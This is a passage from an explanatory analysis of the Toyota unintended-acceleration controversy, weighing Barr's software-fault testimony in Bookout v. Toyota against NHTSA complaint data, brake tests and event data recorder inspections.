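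The death of Task X alone does not easily explain a dangerous surge. If the driver's foot is off the brake when the task dies, pressing the brake should trigger the second processor's check, though Barr said this was not completely reliable. If the foot is already on the brake, the check may not act, but the driver has normally released the accelerator, so the last target throttle angle is close to idle. A large surge then requires something to change the target angle as well. Barr argued that one corruption could both stop the task and change the angle, comparing it to a ricocheting bullet. This is possible, but the tests with a stopped task did not establish it.

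A throttle that sticks at its last angle could explain complaints of cars that wouldn't slow down on a highway, but not complaints of full-power surges from a parking space, where the last angle is small, unless the target angle also changed.

### *Bookout v. Toyota*

In September 2007 Jean Bookout was driving a 2005 Camry in Oklahoma when it failed to stop and crashed. Her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Bookout and Schwarz's family sued. Neither the floor-mat recall nor the sticky-pedal recall covered the model (Koopman, 2014, lecture slides), so the plaintiffs blamed the electronic throttle.

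The car left about 150 feet of skid marks. The plaintiffs argued that these showed Bookout was braking hard while the throttle was open. One of their experts calculated that the car should have stopped sooner with a closed throttle. Barr also cited Mrs. Schwarz's eyewitness account that Bookout was alert and using the brakes. Photographs showed no sign of a trapped pedal, and inspectors found no mechanical fault. The crash recorder in the 2005 Camry did not store data from before a crash.

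Toyota said that Bookout had made a mistake. Its lawyer suggested that she had pumped the accelerator instead of the brake and realized too late to avoid the crash. This could also account for the skid marks, which show that she braked at some point but not which pedal she had been pressing before that. The lawyer's explanation fits less well with the eyewitness account.

Barr told the court that he could not identify the specific software defect with certainty, because restarting the car erases the evidence. He concluded that the undetected death of Task X was more likely than not the cause. He thought this explained a report that the car sped up when Bookout pumped the brakes, since many people who pump the brakes never fully lift their foot.

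On October 24, 2013, the jury found against Toyota, awarded $3 million and decided that the company had acted with "reckless disregard". Jurors still had to consider punitive damages, but Toyota settled within hours, according to Safety Research & Strategies (2013).

Hundreds of other cases were pending in federal court. Barr was also an expert in the first of these to approach trial, and Toyota had asked the judge in August 2013 to exclude his report (Bronstad, 2013, *Toyota Attacks Alleged Evidence of Accelerator Software Bug*). After the Oklahoma verdict, Toyota began a settlement program for the federal claims. It eventually settled more than 250 claims of injury or death, according to Safety Research & Strategies. In 2012, Toyota had separately settled with owners who said their cars had lost value. That settlement was worth more than $1 billion and included brake override for some recent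 models.

The settlements are weak evidence about the cause. A company that has just lost one trial, with a finding of reckless disregard, has good reason to avoid another even if it thinks its software is sound. Not every loss was about software. In 2015 a federal jury awarded $10.94 million over a fatal crash in Minnesota involving a 1996 Camry, which had a mechanical throttle cable. The jury assigned 40 percent of the blame to the driver, Koua Fong Lee.

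### From "could happen" to "did happen"

The jury needed only to find the plaintiffs' explanation more likely than not, but Barr's conclusion still depends on several steps. Something had to corrupt the memory, the corruption had to stop Task X, the throttle had to be open already or open at the same time, and the brake check had to fail. Vehicle tests support the last part of this sequence, while the first part rests on expert judgment about the code.

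Barr reached his conclusion largely by elimination. The mat, the pedal and the brakes showed no fault, and there was evidence that Bookout was braking, so he blamed the software. This reasoning has the same weakness as blaming the driver whenever an inspection finds nothing, because a software fault and a driver's mistake can both leave the car undamaged.

Barr's criteria for similar incidents could also include drivers who had unknowingly pressed the wrong pedal. He counted cases in which the cars had similar software, no mechanical cause was apparent, witnesses described unintended acceleration and nothing contradicted the driver's claim to have used the pedals correctly.

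The skid marks, the stopping distance and the eyewitness account are more useful, because they would be less likely if Bookout had been pressing only the accelerator. How much they should count depends on how often each kind of failure happens.

### Failures too rare to find by testing

Suppose the software causes a dangerous surge once in every billion hours of driving, which is about the limit aviation regulators set for the most catastrophic failures in airliners. If 15.7 million Toyotas with the electronic throttle were each driven for 400 hours a year, they would run for 6.28 billion hours in total and have about six surges a year.

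Testing would be unlikely to find such a fault. NASA cited 35 million miles of system tests that Toyota ran between 2005 and 2010. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is about 1.2 million hours. If the fault caused one failure per billion hours, the chance of seeing one in those tests would be roughly 1 in 860. For a 95 percent chance, Toyota would have needed 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 cars running day and night for a year. Toyota also reported 11 million hours of tests on individual modules, but these would not reveal a fault caused by tasks interfering with one another.

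Toyota's clean test record is therefore almost no evidence against a fault this rare, but such a fault would also explain very few complaints. NASA identified 3,054 complaints of unintended acceleration in Toyotas from 2000 to 2010, or about 280 a year. Six failures a year would account for around 2 percent of them, even if every failure led to a complaint.

To account for all the complaints, the software would have to fail about 45 times as often, or once in 22 million hours. Toyota's road tests would probably have missed that too, since they had only about a 5 percent chance of producing at least one failure. If only one failure in ten led to a complaint, the failure rate would be ten times higher, and the tests would have had about a 40 percent chance of producing at least one failure. Testing therefore cannot rule out that a software fault caused most of the complaints, but that is no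 reason to think such a fault is that common.

The software failure rate also affects how to judge the Oklahoma crash. NHTSA's figure of 16,000 pedal-error crashes a year covers all of the roughly 250 million vehicles in the country. If Toyotas with the electronic throttle have a proportionate share, they are in about 1,000 of these crashes a year. With six software failures a year, driver error would be about 160 times as likely as a software fault before anyone looks at the evidence from a particular crash. The skid marks and the eyewitness account would have to be very strong evidence to overcome this. If the software failed 45 times as often, driver error would be less than four times as likely, and the same evidence could easily make a software fault the more likely cause. Nobody has measured the true failure rate.

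## What the complaint counts can and cannot show

Nobody has measured how often a Toyota's throttle opens by itself, so both sides have relied on the complaints that drivers sent to NHTSA. Critics of Toyota point out that complaints about the Camry rose steeply once it had an electronic throttle. NHTSA answers that publicity prompted many of the complaints and that most describe accidents typical of a driver pressing the accelerator instead of the brake. Both sides are right about the numbers but disagree about whether the rise is evidence of an electronic defect.

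### How NHTSA built its sample

Drivers who complain to NHTSA pick the part of the car they think failed. The form has no option for unintended acceleration, so someone whose car surged might choose speed control, the brakes or the engine. In early 2010 NHTSA therefore searched the text of all 426,911 complaints it had received since January 2000 for words such as "surge", "lunge" and "stuck pedal". Staff read the 19,269 complaints the search found and kept the 11,454 that alleged unintended acceleration. Of these, 9,701 concerned cars from model years 1998 to 2010, and 3,054 of those were Toyotas.

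As a check, staff also looked for Camry complaints that drivers had filed under "vehicle speed control". They found 381 that the word search had missed, of which 146 alleged unintended acceleration, or about 13 percent of the relevant Camry complaints. NHTSA left the 146 out because they described much the same mix of incidents as the rest.

At least three reviewers read each of the 831 complaints about Camrys with the electronic throttle, and NASA reported that some described cars that were working as designed. NASA relied partly on guesswork when it classed 540 of the complaints as possible electronic faults with large throttle openings. Quality Control Systems Corp. found that the 540 included complaints from drivers who said the brakes had stopped the car, and one from a driver who wrote only that the car had accelerated during parking and hit a wall.

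### Where the surges began

NHTSA could work out the starting speed for a little over half of the 9,701 complaints. Most of the surges began at a standstill or below 15 miles an hour:

| | All makes | Toyota | Camry with electronic throttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints with a known starting speed | 5,512 | 2,244 | 664 |
| Began below 15 mph | 69% | 68% | 74% |
| Crashes that began below 15 mph | 84% | 85% | 88% |
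| Complaints that involved a crash | 37% | 46% | 58% |

Toyotas make up two-fifths of the "all makes" column. Without them, about 70 percent of the complaints and 83 percent of the crashes began below 15 miles an hour, so the similarity remains. This suggests that most of the surges had a cause common to many makes, such as pedal misapplication. But other carmakers were also adopting electronic throttles, and a fault that appeared only at idle would produce the same pattern.

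Only 21 percent of the surges in Toyota complaints began from a complete standstill, compared with about 46 percent for other makes, and more began while the car was rolling slowly. In parking maneuvers, Toyota drivers were about three times as likely to be entering a space as leaving one. NHTSA did not explain why Toyota's complaints differed. A driver entering a space has to move a foot to the brake and may press the wrong pedal, but the throttle is also close to idle at that moment.

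### Publicity

Of the Toyota complaints, 71 percent arrived after the company announced its pedal entrapment recall in October 2009, and 43 percent arrived in February and March 2010, around the time of the congressional hearings. A smaller spike occurred in March 2004, when the press reported that NHTSA was investigating the Camry's electronic throttle.

Much of the increase in complaints came from people reporting old incidents. Over the decade, 64 percent of people who complained to NHTSA about any problem did so within a month of the incident. In early 2010, only 42 percent of complaints about unintended acceleration were that recent, and 26 percent described incidents more than a year old. Complaints about other makes rose too. NASA suggested that some drivers had not known they could complain, some had thought the incident too trivial, and some hoped for money.

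A late complaint can still be accurate, and publicity may have uncovered real failures that nobody had reported. But the jump in complaints in 2009 and 2010 is very weak evidence that the cars had become more dangerous. The roughly 900 complaints made before the recall, 29 percent of the total, are better evidence.

Publicity had a similar effect on reports of deaths. By the end of 2010, NHTSA had received 75 complaints about fatal incidents, covering 93 deaths. Only 11 of the complaints, covering 15 deaths, had arrived before the October 2009 recall, and the other 64 came in the following fifteen months. Of the 39 that arrived by early March 2010, half concerned crashes more than two years old, some of them from 2001.

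In 22 of the 75 cases, the car had no electronic throttle, so an electronic throttle fault could not have caused the crash. Among the others, NHTSA found 12 crashes in which police believed alcohol or drugs were the main factor and 11 in which police reports suggested a medical emergency. The figure of 93 is therefore a count of deaths that people reported or asked about, drawn from a deliberately broad search by NHTSA. It is not an estimate of how many people the throttle killed, nor is it an upper limit, because some families may never have contacted the agency.

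### The Camry before and after 2002

The best statistic for Toyota's critics is the rise in Camry complaints, from 110 for the generation with a cable throttle to 544 for the next one, which had an electronic throttle.

| Camry model years | 1998–2001 | 2002–2006 | 2007–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle | Cable | Electronic | Electronic |
| Complaints | 110 | 544 | 304 |
| Crashes | 56 | 341 | 96 |
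| Complaints of a low-speed surge while braking | 48% | 69% | 25% |
| Complaints of a surge at road speed after releasing the accelerator | 12% | 3% | 23% |

These figures are counts, and a count depends on several things at once:

complaints = cars on the road × years on the road × surges per car per year × chance that a driver reports a surge

Only the third of these concerns the car's safety. The count rose from 110 to 544, a factor of about 4.9. The electronic group covers five model years and the cable group four. If Toyota sold the same number of Camrys each year, the extra year explains a factor of 1.25 and leaves a factor of about 4 to explain.

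The cars with cable throttles were older and had more years in which to surge, so adjusting for this alone would widen the gap between them and the cars with electronic throttles. But large surges in Camrys were most common in the first 10,000 miles, and many 1998 and 1999 cars had driven those miles before NHTSA's sample began in January 2000. The sample would have missed any surges in those miles, which could make the gap look wider than it was.

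The complaint counts cannot show whether surges became more common or drivers reported a larger share of them. If drivers reported one surge in ten in both generations, a fourfold rise in complaints would mean four times as many surges, but if they reported one in twenty before 2002 and one in five afterward, the same rise would mean no change in surges. NASA added that drivers who recover control are probably less likely to complain than those who crash, and that owners of family cars may report at different rates from owners of sports cars. It concluded that comparing models by their complaints was "qualitative at best".

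About three-quarters of the rise in complaints came from drivers who said the car surged at low speed as they braked. So if the electronic throttle made the Camry more dangerous, most of the complaints it added were the kind that a throttle fault explains least well.

### Complaints from before the San Diego crash

Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *Electronic Throttle Control Systems in Toyota Consumer Complaints to NHTSA* (2010) uses only complaints that arrived before the San Diego crash, to avoid the effect of the publicity in 2009 and 2010. Lawyers for people suing Toyota, including the Bookout and Schwarz families, paid for the work, but the paper prints its counts for each model year, so anyone can check the arithmetic.

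The consultancy calculated the share of all complaints about a car that concerned speed control. Including other complaints, such as those about airbags or paint, roughly controls for the number of cars and how readily their owners write to NHTSA. The share was 11 percent for Camrys with a throttle cable and 29 percent for unrecalled Camrys with the electronic throttle.

In the consultancy's counts, other complaints rose from about 177 per model year for the cable cars to about 194 for the electronic ones, so the larger share of speed-control complaints was not due to a fall in other complaints. Speed-control complaints rose from 21 to about 80 per model year, about a fourfold increase even without the complaints that followed the San Diego crash.

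The paper also gives an odds ratio of 3.76, where the odds are the number of speed-control complaints divided by the number of all other complaints. The equation behind that figure implies that speed control made up only 4 percent of complaints about cars with throttle cables, but the paper itself reports 11 percent. Dividing the odds directly gives about 3.5, which is a safer figure and leads to the same conclusion.

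The publicity of 2004 could still have affected the result, because the investigation that year named the 2002 and 2003 Camrys. The model-year counts allow a partial test:

| Camry model years | Throttle | Speed-control complaints | All complaints | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2001 | Cable | 63 | 593 | 11% |
| 2002–2003 | Electronic | 217 | 704 | 31% |
| 2004–2005 | Electronic | 101 | 388 | 26% |

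The 2004 investigation did not cover the later cars, but their share was still more than twice that of the cars with cable throttles. The test is imperfect because petitions in 2005 and 2006 did cover the later cars and attracted some press. Kane and colleagues said that a separate analysis had found higher complaint rates for Camrys with electronic throttles before any news reports, which would be a stronger answer to NHTSA.

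The "speed control" category also includes complaints about other problems. Of the 381 extra Camry complaints that NHTSA found by using it, 235 did not allege unintended acceleration. This would distort the comparison only if the electronic cars had more of these irrelevant complaints. They probably did, since drivers of the 2002–2006 cars complained more often of hesitation and lurching, but those complaints make up less than a tenth of the rise in NHTSA's own sample.

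Publicity is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, and owners of the 2002 Camry and its successors probably did have more to complain about. But Toyota redesigned the whole car that year. According to the Transportation Research Board study, NHTSA's testers found that the new accelerator and the brake took somewhat similar force to press, and speculated that drivers might find the two pedals harder to tell apart by feel. NHTSA's pedal measurements gave it no reason to think that drivers would confuse them more often in a Camry than in other cars. Still, a new pedal could increase driver errors in the same year that the electronics arrived, and the complaint data would look the same as if the electronics were at fault.

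### Other models

If the electronic throttle itself caused surges, complaints about other Toyota models should have risen when those models got it. NASA found that complaints rose slightly for some models, fell slightly for others and did not change for the rest. This is the best evidence in the complaint data against an electronic defect common to all the cars. But NASA was comparing complaint counts, which have the same weaknesses as the Camry figures.

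Kane, Liberman and colleagues (2010) argued in *Update Report* that the Camry, the Lexus ES and the Tacoma stood out after they received the electronic throttle and that NHTSA should have examined what their designs had in common. Among vehicles that Toyota had not recalled, speed control's share of complaints also rose for the Lexus, from 18 to 32 percent, and for the Tacoma, from 5 to 18 percent. But the numbers are small. The Tacoma's 18 percent is 7 complaints out of 38, and the Lexus's initial 18 percent is 8 out of 45. The Lexus ES is also the Camry's sister car, so it isn't an independent case.

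A fault in the parts or software of particular models could explain why only some models were affected. It would also mean that electronic throttles in general were not the problem.

### The rates that exist

NHTSA published no rate that compares Camrys with cable throttles to those with electronic ones. It said the two electronic generations had comparable rates of complaints and crashes after adjusting for the number of cars and their time on the road, but gave no figures.

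The complaint rates can be roughly adjusted for time on the road. The 2002–2006 cars made up 57 percent of the 3.4 million Camrys with electronic throttles, or about 1.9 million. They had about 28 complaints and 18 crashes per 100,000 cars, against 21 complaints and 7 crashes for the 2007–2010 cars. If the older cars had averaged six years on the road by March 2010 and the newer ones two and a half, the older cars had about 5 complaints per 100,000 cars a year and the newer ones about 8, but both had about 3 crashes.

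Tin whiskers were much less likely to cause a short in the newer cars' pedals, so if whiskers had caused most of the crashes, the crash rate should have dropped sharply in model year 2007. It apparently did not, although floor mats caused some of the newer cars' crashes and may have hidden part of a decline.

Comparisons between makes are no more conclusive. In its 2003 review of the Lexus GS and LS, which had electronic throttles, NHTSA adjusted for production and found complaint rates no higher than those of similar cars. The Truth About Cars (2010), a car website, counted complaints from before Toyota's floor-mat warning of September 2009 and found 4.81 per 100,000 cars sold for Toyota and 3.12 for Ford. It called Toyota's lead marginal, though Toyota's rate was about 50% higher. Later that year, the site's *Unintended Acceleration In Toyotas* (2010) reported that Volvo's rate was nearly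 identical to Toyota's. These figures adjust for sales but not for drivers' ages or owners' willingness to complain.

A very high complaint rate is a good reason to examine a car, but it does not show what caused the surges. NHTSA calculated in 1988 that the Audi 5000 had drawn 556 complaints per 100,000 cars, compared with an average of 28 for all makes, yet investigators blamed pedal errors.

### How the National Academies and the statisticians judged the data

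The National Academies committee concluded in the Transportation Research Board study that the complaints were good enough for their main purpose, because NHTSA had used them to notice an increase in high-power surges that did not look like pedal misapplication and to trace it to floor mats. The committee also thought NHTSA was justified in closing its investigation of the electronic throttle, but it based that judgment on the crash recorders and NASA's study as well as the complaints.

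Committee members read hundreds of the complaints and confirmed that the "vehicle speed control" category missed relevant cases and included irrelevant ones. The totals also depend heavily on the counting method. The Transportation Department's inspector general counted 13,778 complaints of unintended acceleration from 2002 to 2009, about 4 percent of all complaints, but nobody read them individually. NHTSA, which did read them, put the share at about 2 percent.

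The committee's view that the complaint data could reveal a defect is consistent with NASA's view that the data could not measure how often it occurred. But NHTSA's success with floor mats is little evidence of whether it would have noticed a fault that leaves nothing to inspect.

Quality Control Systems Corp. said its figures gave grounds to reject Toyota's claim that there was "no indication" of an electronic malfunction, but it did not claim that any car it had singled out definitely had a defect. That is a fair reading, and the figures justified a serious investigation of the throttle in 2010.

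### Data that would settle the point

A better test would count crashes without relying on drivers to complain. Researchers could take police reports from states that record parking-lot crashes and count the cars that sped into something from a standstill or a crawl, whatever the driver said about the cause. Dividing the count for each model year by the number of registered cars from that year would give a crash rate. They would also need to adjust for the driver's age, because older drivers have more of these accidents.

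Toyota and other makers introduced electronic throttles in different years, which would help to separate their effect from that of other changes. If the electronics caused surges, each model's crash rate should rise in the year it received them, even if its pedals and body stayed the same. If the rate rose only in models with new pedals, the pedals would be the likelier cause.

Such a study would need data from many states to detect a small effect. North Carolina has about 3 percent of the US population, so perhaps 58,000 of the 2002–2006 Camrys were there. NHTSA's national figure of 16,000 pedal-error crashes a year implies about 22 such crashes among those cars in six years. A fourfold rise, to about 88, would be unmistakable, but a rise of a quarter, to about 27, could easily be chance.

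## What the brakes and the crash recorders show

Most drivers who reported a surge in a parking space said they were braking when it happened. Engineers can check this by measuring whether the brakes hold a car against a wide-open throttle, and by reading what the car's event data recorder stored in the seconds before a crash.

### Why a first firm press stops the car

Most cars have a brake booster, which uses the partial vacuum in the engine's air intake to add to the force of the driver's foot. In the Camrys that NHTSA tested for its 2011 assessment, the booster multiplied that force five or six times. A wide-open throttle lets in air that removes most of the vacuum, but the booster holds a reserve, so the first press of the brake pedal still gets full assistance.

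NHTSA's engineers used a compressed-air cylinder to press the brake with a set force while the throttle was wide open:

| Task at full throttle | Power assistance | Force on the brake pedal |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a stationary Camry still | Working | 15 to 44 pounds |
| Hold a stationary Camry still | Used up | 87 to 268 pounds |
| Stop a Camry, or almost stop it, from 65 mph | Working, one continuous press | 112 pounds or less |

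The federal brake standard allows at most 112 pounds of pedal force in its tests, and NHTSA thought nearly every driver could manage 44. The brakes in these tests were almost new and started cool, so a neglected car would do somewhat worse. At parking speed the brakes have plenty of margin, because a car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed. At 10 miles an hour, a car has about 1/42 of the energy it has at 65.

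NHTSA also tested a 2005 Camry with the larger six-cylinder engine after depleting the brakes' power assistance. At speeds up to 30 miles an hour, with the throttle 35 degrees open, 112 pounds of force on the brake pedal slowed the car at more than 0.25 g. At 0.25 g, a car stops from 30 miles an hour in about 120 feet, compared with roughly 40 feet under ordinary hard braking at about 0.8 g.

A brake failure normally leaves traces. A fluid leak makes the pedal soft, a failed booster makes it hard, and a mechanic should find either fault afterward. NHTSA knew of no surge that had coincided with a brake failure. In a passage reprinted in the Federal Register (2016), the National Academies committee wrote that if nothing explains why the brakes failed, looking for causes other than pedal misapplication "is not likely to be useful".

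Kane and colleagues objected that NHTSA had assumed vacuum-assisted brakes in every Toyota. Toyota's hybrids use an electric pump, which can overheat or lose power, and a fault in the anti-lock system might reduce braking by about 25 percent. These faults can weaken the brakes, but a 25 percent loss would raise the force needed to hold the most demanding of NHTSA's Camrys from 44 pounds to only about 58. A failed pump would matter more, though it would have to fail at the same moment as the throttle and then recover. Kane and colleagues also wrote, incorrectly, that neither agency had described any tests with the brakes applied. NHTSA described the tests above.

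The brake tests do not cover cases in which the driver was not yet braking. If a fault opened the throttle of a car rolling at 5 miles an hour, ten feet from a wall, and the car accelerated at 0.4 g, it would hit the wall in about 0.8 seconds. That is perhaps before the driver could react, in which case good brakes would not help. So the brake evidence counts against the many accounts in which the driver was already braking or had several seconds to brake.

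### Why brakes can fail on a highway

Two things can weaken working brakes during a surge, and both take time. The first is pumping the brake pedal. Some drivers whose accelerator pedals were trapped told NHTSA that they had at first braked only to control their speed, or had pumped the brakes because the car was not slowing. With the throttle open, the first few presses use up the brake booster's vacuum reserve, which cannot refill until the throttle closes. The driver then has to supply all the braking force at a speed where the car is hardest to stop.

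The second is heat. Brakes turn the car's motion into heat, and with an open throttle they have to absorb the engine's power as well. After several miles the friction material overheats and grips less, which is called brake fade. NHTSA found heat-damaged pads in Lexus sedans after long highway surges, including the one that ended in the 2009 crash near San Diego. It had seen such damage only where a trapped pedal had held the throttle wide open. Its open-throttle tests did not reproduce the damage, although the engineers had not tried to find out what it takes to cause fade.

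Overheated brakes and loss of vacuum assist do not explain incidents in parking spaces, where the brakes are cool and the surge lasts a few seconds. Only a few drivers in low-speed incidents said they had pumped the pedal, and they said they did so because the first press had not worked. Pumping therefore cannot explain why the first press failed. Nor can the software fault Barr proposed, which would persist through braking, because the brakes act on the wheels whatever is holding the throttle open.

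### What Toyota's recorders stored

Toyota's event data recorder is part of the computer that fires the airbags. NHTSA's *Background information regarding Toyota EDRs* (2011) describes how it works. Once a second, the recorder reads the road speed, engine speed, accelerator pedal voltage and state of the brake-light switch from the car's data network. It keeps the last five sets of readings in temporary memory. When it senses an impact, it saves them and adds a sixth set from the moment of impact.

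Hitting a curb or a pothole can trigger the recorder, but hard braking or acceleration cannot. If an airbag fires, the recorder locks the data. Otherwise, later impacts can overwrite it.

The accelerator reading is about 0.78 volts with the pedal released and about 3.7 volts with the pedal on the floor. The brake reading is either on or off, so it shows whether the driver pressed the pedal but not how hard. The speed is an average from the wheels that the engine drives. According to NHTSA's *Reading Toyota EDR Outputs of Pre-Crash Data* (2011), it is too high when a wheel spins and too low when a wheel locks.

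Many older recorders stored only what happened after an impact. According to NHTSA (2011), the Camry and the Lexus ES 350 began storing pre-crash data in model year 2007, and the Corolla in 2009. The 2002–2006 Camry, which drew the most complaints, has no such data, so NHTSA could not include it in its field inspections.

This is a serious gap, because the newer Camrys also had a different type of pedal sensor. The evidence about the older cars is indirect. Their owners mostly described a surge at low speed while braking, which is the kind of account investigators could check against recorder data in newer cars.

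### How NHTSA checked the readers

In early 2010 Toyota said it had only one device in North America, a prototype, that could read its recorders. NHTSA received its first reader in March and had ten by mid-April. As Kane and colleagues pointed out, Toyota warned in its manual that the recorder's accuracy was "still being validated" and that users needed other evidence to corroborate the data.

NHTSA therefore ran its own tests, described in its *Event Data Recorder* (2011). Engineers fitted two 2007 Camrys and a 2008 Highlander with separate instruments that took 200 readings a second. They drove each car into the back of a moving pickup truck, going 2 to 5 miles an hour faster than the truck, while varying the pressure on both pedals. They compared about 200 values from the recorders with their own measurements. After allowing for delays of up to about half a second, they found that all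 the values agreed, to within 1.5 miles an hour for speed and 0.1 volts for the accelerator.

NHTSA (2011) compared software versions and also reported that all ten readers gave identical results from one recorder. The only important change between versions was to the accelerator display. Until May 2010 the software showed only "off", "middle" or "full", and "off" could mean a pedal pressed a third of the way down. Later versions showed the voltage.

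In one Corolla, the software labeled two accelerator readings "FALSE". Investigators bought the car, checked its pedals and traced the label to a wrong voltage scale that a user had entered. The voltages were correct.

The other was a 2007 Tundra pickup that had left the road at about 75 miles an hour and hit a tree, killing the driver. Toyota's software first gave a change in speed of 177 miles an hour, which is impossible. Toyota blamed a translation error, and the corrected software gave 1.4 miles an hour, which Kane and colleagues considered just as impossible for a wrecked truck. NHTSA's *Report of Fatal Crash* (2011) concluded that the airbag had fired when the truck hit a fence post, so the memory had locked before the truck reached the tree. Investigators found other Tundras whose airbags had fired at very small changes in speed, which supports this explanation. Both versions of the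 software gave the same pre-crash readings, but critics still had reason to be wary of software that had made such a large error.

Researchers outside the agency later tested the recorders too. NHTSA cites *Accuracy of Event Data in the 2010 and 2011 Toyota Camry* (Ruth, Daily and Bartlett, 2012) among the papers that confirmed the limits set by the slow sampling.

The track tests show that a Toyota with no faults records pedal use correctly, but they cannot show what a car with a faulty pedal sensor would record.

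### The 58 inspections

NHTSA carried out its 58 inspections between March and August 2010. About half of the cases came from complaints to the agency, and the rest came from the police, Toyota, news reports, insurers and others. They were not a random sample, because the impact had to be strong enough to trigger the recorder, the car had to be within reach, and the owner had to agree. NHTSA had 579 complaints about crashes in Toyotas with suitable recorders. Of these, 114 were recent enough to pursue, and investigators visited 22 of them.

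| What NHTSA concluded | Crashes |
|---|---|
| No usable recorder data | 6 |
| Not unintended acceleration | 12 |
| Accelerator trapped by a floor mat | 1 |
| Pedal misapplication, no braking | 29 |
| Pedal misapplication, braking only at impact or in the last second or so | 6 |
| Pedal misapplication, braking early and then none | 2 |
| Pedal misapplication, braking partway through | 1 |
| Pedal misapplication, both pedals together | 1 |
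| **Total** | **58** |

In five of the six cases without data, the impact was probably too weak to trigger the recorder. In the sixth, a repair shop had apparently replaced the recorder.

The twelve cases in the second row include five of the six fatal crashes. In six of the twelve, the car left its lane or the road, usually at high speed, with no significant braking. Three cars ran into vehicles ahead. One driver failed to yield at a stop sign, and another was pressing the accelerator to park when the car climbed a curb. In the last case, the driver told police that the accelerator had stuck, but the recorder showed that the pedal was released and the car was braking hard, at close to 0.8 g.

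Kane and colleagues objected to including crashes without witnesses in a study of unintended acceleration. NHTSA had included them in preliminary figures in August 2010, but the final report separated them out, which answers the objection.

In 35 of the 39 crashes that NHTSA attributed to pedal misapplication, the driver either never touched the brake or touched it too late to matter. The accelerator reading was steady or rising in 35 of the 39 crashes and spiked briefly in the other four. Twenty-four of the drivers were 65 or older. Most of the crashes were parking accidents. NHTSA's main report says that 28 of the 39 surges began at 15 miles an hour or less, but the case-by-case table in NHTSA (2011) lists only 25.

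In a typical case, the driver of a 2007 Camry was slowing for traffic at about 27 miles an hour. She reported that the car sped up when she pressed the brake and sped up more when she pressed harder. The recorder showed the accelerator going from released to almost fully pressed in about two seconds, with no braking. If her foot was on the accelerator, the engine would be expected to respond to it this way. It would be a strange coincidence if a random fault produced the same response.

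In the trapped-pedal case, the driver of a 2007 Lexus ES 350 said that he was braking, at one point with both feet, and the recorder data matched his account. These recorders could therefore show a driver braking against an open throttle, but in the other cars they usually did not.

The evidence for pedal misapplication was weakest in the case of a 2004 Lexus LS 430 that accelerated down a parking garage ramp. All six accelerator readings were 3.36 volts. The driver reported pressing the brake with both feet, and the recorder showed braking for about two seconds, during which the car slowed from 29 to 22 miles an hour. The brake reading then changed to off and the car sped up again. A steady voltage could come from a foot on the floor, a trapped pedal or an electrical fault. Inspectors found nothing wrong with the circuits. NHTSA attributed the event to misapplication, partly because the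 driver seemed to have taken both feet off the brake.

The inspections are strong evidence that most crashes of this kind came from pedal errors, but they cannot exclude a rare fault. If an electronic fault caused one in twenty such crashes, and the 40 cases of genuine unintended acceleration were a random sample, there would still be a 13 percent chance (0.95 to the 40th power) that none of them involved such a fault.

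### Could the recorder be wrong about the pedals?

The recorder gets its accelerator reading from the engine control module, the computer suspected of causing the acceleration. James Stobie raised this problem in a 2015 petition after his wife's Lexus crashed into a building. NHTSA replied in the Federal Register that it had always known where the reading came from, and that nobody had identified a reproducible fault that led to false readings.

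If a short circuit produced the same signal as a pressed pedal, as in Gilbert's demonstration, the crash recorder would store the false voltage. The accelerator reading alone therefore can't show whether the driver pressed the pedal or a fault of this kind produced the signal.

The brake reading is better evidence than the accelerator reading because it comes from a separate switch and reaches the recorder by a different path. If the 29 drivers with no recorded braking were pressing the brake, the switch in each car would have had to fail just as the throttle opened, and the brakes would have had to fail too. A stopped software task also explains many of the cases poorly. If it left an old accelerator value in memory, the reading should have stayed constant, but it rose in 23 of the 39 cases.

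Slow sampling causes a different problem. The recorder takes a reading once a second, when the accelerator value may be half a second old but the brake value is current, so one row of data can mix different moments. NHTSA's *Supplemental Report, DP14-003, EDR Examples* includes a 2010 Corolla whose speed rose from 5 to 8.7 miles an hour while the accelerator reading was still "released". The next reading showed the accelerator fully pressed and the brake still off, so the delay explains the mismatch well.

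The explanation is less convincing when no reading shows the accelerator pressed. In Kathy Ruginis's crash, the last three readings showed the accelerator released while the car was speeding up, and the brake was on at impact. NHTSA proposed that she had pressed the accelerator between readings. Safety Research & Strategies' *NHTSA Denies Toyota Unintended Acceleration Defect Petition* called this logic "contradictory and tortured". NHTSA may be right, because a quick press could fall between two readings, but the recorder would then provide no direct evidence of it.

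Kane and colleagues found another conflict in the data from a 2007 RAV4 from the 58 inspections. The recorder showed the accelerator pressed and the brake off, which should have made the car speed up at 0.3 to 0.5 g, but it slowed at 0.25 g. They thought the driver was probably braking and the recorder failed to register it.

The recorded speed of a 2010 Corolla in NHTSA's files similarly fell from 47 to 40 miles an hour in one second, with the accelerator on the floor and no braking. The car had apparently crossed a lawn before hitting a fence. Wheels spinning on grass would make the speed reading too high until they gripped again, so the car may never have been going 47. Wheelspin or a bump might also explain the RAV4's readings, but this is a guess without a more detailed record.

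### What would settle a single crash

The most useful addition would be a second accelerator pedal sensor, wired directly to the recorder and not to the engine control module. If both sensors showed a pressed pedal, an electrical fault would be very unlikely. Recording brake pressure would show how hard the driver had pressed the brake, which an on-off switch cannot. A camera pointed at the pedals would show most directly which pedal the driver had pressed.

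NHTSA photographed the footwell on the driver's side of a Corolla from the front passenger seat and found it hard to tell which pedal the driver's foot was on. This weakens the accounts of passengers who said they saw the driver braking.

Some cars already keep a partial second record of pedal use. The control unit in Stobie's hybrid Lexus received signals directly from the accelerator sensor and the brake switch, and it logged any time both pedals were pressed together. It logged none, which supported NHTSA's conclusion that the driver pressed the brake only after releasing the accelerator. But the control unit and the engine computer used the same accelerator sensor, so the record was not fully independent.

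In 2011 the U.S. Department of Transportation announced that NHTSA was considering a rule to require crash recorders in all passenger vehicles. NHTSA proposed the rule in 2012 but withdrew it in 2019. Its existing rule, Part 563 of the federal transportation regulations, sets standards for the recorders that carmakers choose to install. Toyota designed its recorders to be compatible with Part 563 from the 2012 generation onward. The recorder in a 2013 Corolla took readings every half second. In December 2024 NHTSA adopted a rule that extends the pre-crash record from 5 seconds to 20 and requires ten readings a second.

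A recorder that stored twenty seconds of data would capture most parking surges in full, and at ten readings a second it would be unlikely to miss a press of the accelerator. But if its only source for pedal position were the pedal sensors, it would still record a false signal from them as a pressed pedal.

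## What the United States penalised Toyota for

In 2010 the United States imposed civil fines on Toyota for reporting defects late, and a criminal charge followed in 2014. None of the penalties concerned the electronic throttle.

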